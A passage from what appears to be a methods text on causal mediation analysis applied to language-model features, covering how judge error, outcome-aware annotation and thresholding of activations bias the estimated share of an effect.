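An analyst can correct for the probe's error rates if they are known, and otherwise can try a range of plausible values, as in a study of antipsychotic drugs and mortality described in *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*. The mediators were medical events that were sometimes missing from the records. For some of these events, the estimated share grew as the percentage assumed to be recorded fell from 75% to 25%.

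Hochstedler Webb and Wells developed methods that estimate the error rates without verified readings, but need a variable that predicts when misreadings happen and a measurement that is better than guessing. In their data on 20,000 births, the mediator was a diagnosis of high blood pressure in pregnancy, which doctors often miss. Their preferred correction raised the indirect odds ratio for the mother's age from 1.009 to 1.034. However, the reported total effect fell while the direct and indirect effects both rose, so the published figures don't give a consistent share.

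Random errors by the judge that labels the answers do much less damage to the share. If the judge catches a fraction s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, then

labelled rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

Every difference between rates is multiplied by the same factor, s − f, which cancels when one difference is divided by another. With s at 90% and f at 5%, the total effect in the invented log falls from 31.5 to 26.8 points, but the share on the rate scale stays at 42.9%. On the log-odds scale, the share falls only slightly, from 41.3% to 41.1%.

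This works only if the judge makes the same errors everywhere. If a sinister tone leads the judge to flag 20% of the harmless answers with the feature on, the estimated share rises from 42.9% to 47.0%. Activation patching would not fix this, because the same judge would label the patched answers.

The problem is worse when the measurement of the mediator depends on the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to annotate their transcripts and gave it each run's final score to show what harm looked like. They instructed it not to reason backwards from the outcome and to support every positive finding with a quotation. Even so, a bad score may make the model more likely to report signs that somebody noticed. Hiding the score would have removed that risk.

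### Cutting an activation into on and off

Analysts often turn a continuous activation into an on-off feature by choosing a threshold, which simplifies the tables and formulas but discards information. This has the same effect as measurement error, even when the activation was measured perfectly. Among answers counted as "on", activations may still be higher in the fine-tuned model than in the original model, and the regression attributes the effect of that difference to the direct path.

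The earlier example, in which the average of a normally distributed mediator rose from 0 to 1, shows the problem. Suppose an analyst calls the feature "on" whenever its activation is above 0.5.

| How the analyst records the activation | Exact log-odds share | Rare-outcome share |
|---|---|---|
| As a continuous value | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| As on or off | 40.4% | 31.9% |

The threshold alone lowers the exact share by about 20 percentage points. It also brings back the rare-outcome formula's error for on-off mediators, which subtracts more than eight further points.

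Thresholding doesn't always shrink the estimate. Linden re-analysed an experiment in which a welfare-to-work programme might have affected mothers' depression by getting them into jobs. Recording employment as yes or no gave an indirect effect of −0.87 points on the depression scale, and using three ordered categories gave almost the same result. Using the number of quarters worked gave −0.62, but he also switched to the classifier-based weights, so the coding may not explain the whole difference.

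Estimating the share does not require a threshold on the activation. An analyst can put the continuous activation into the outcome model and average the predicted rates over the activation's fitted distribution in each language model. A sparse-autoencoder feature is usually zero, so its mediator model can have two parts, one for whether the feature is active and another for how strongly.
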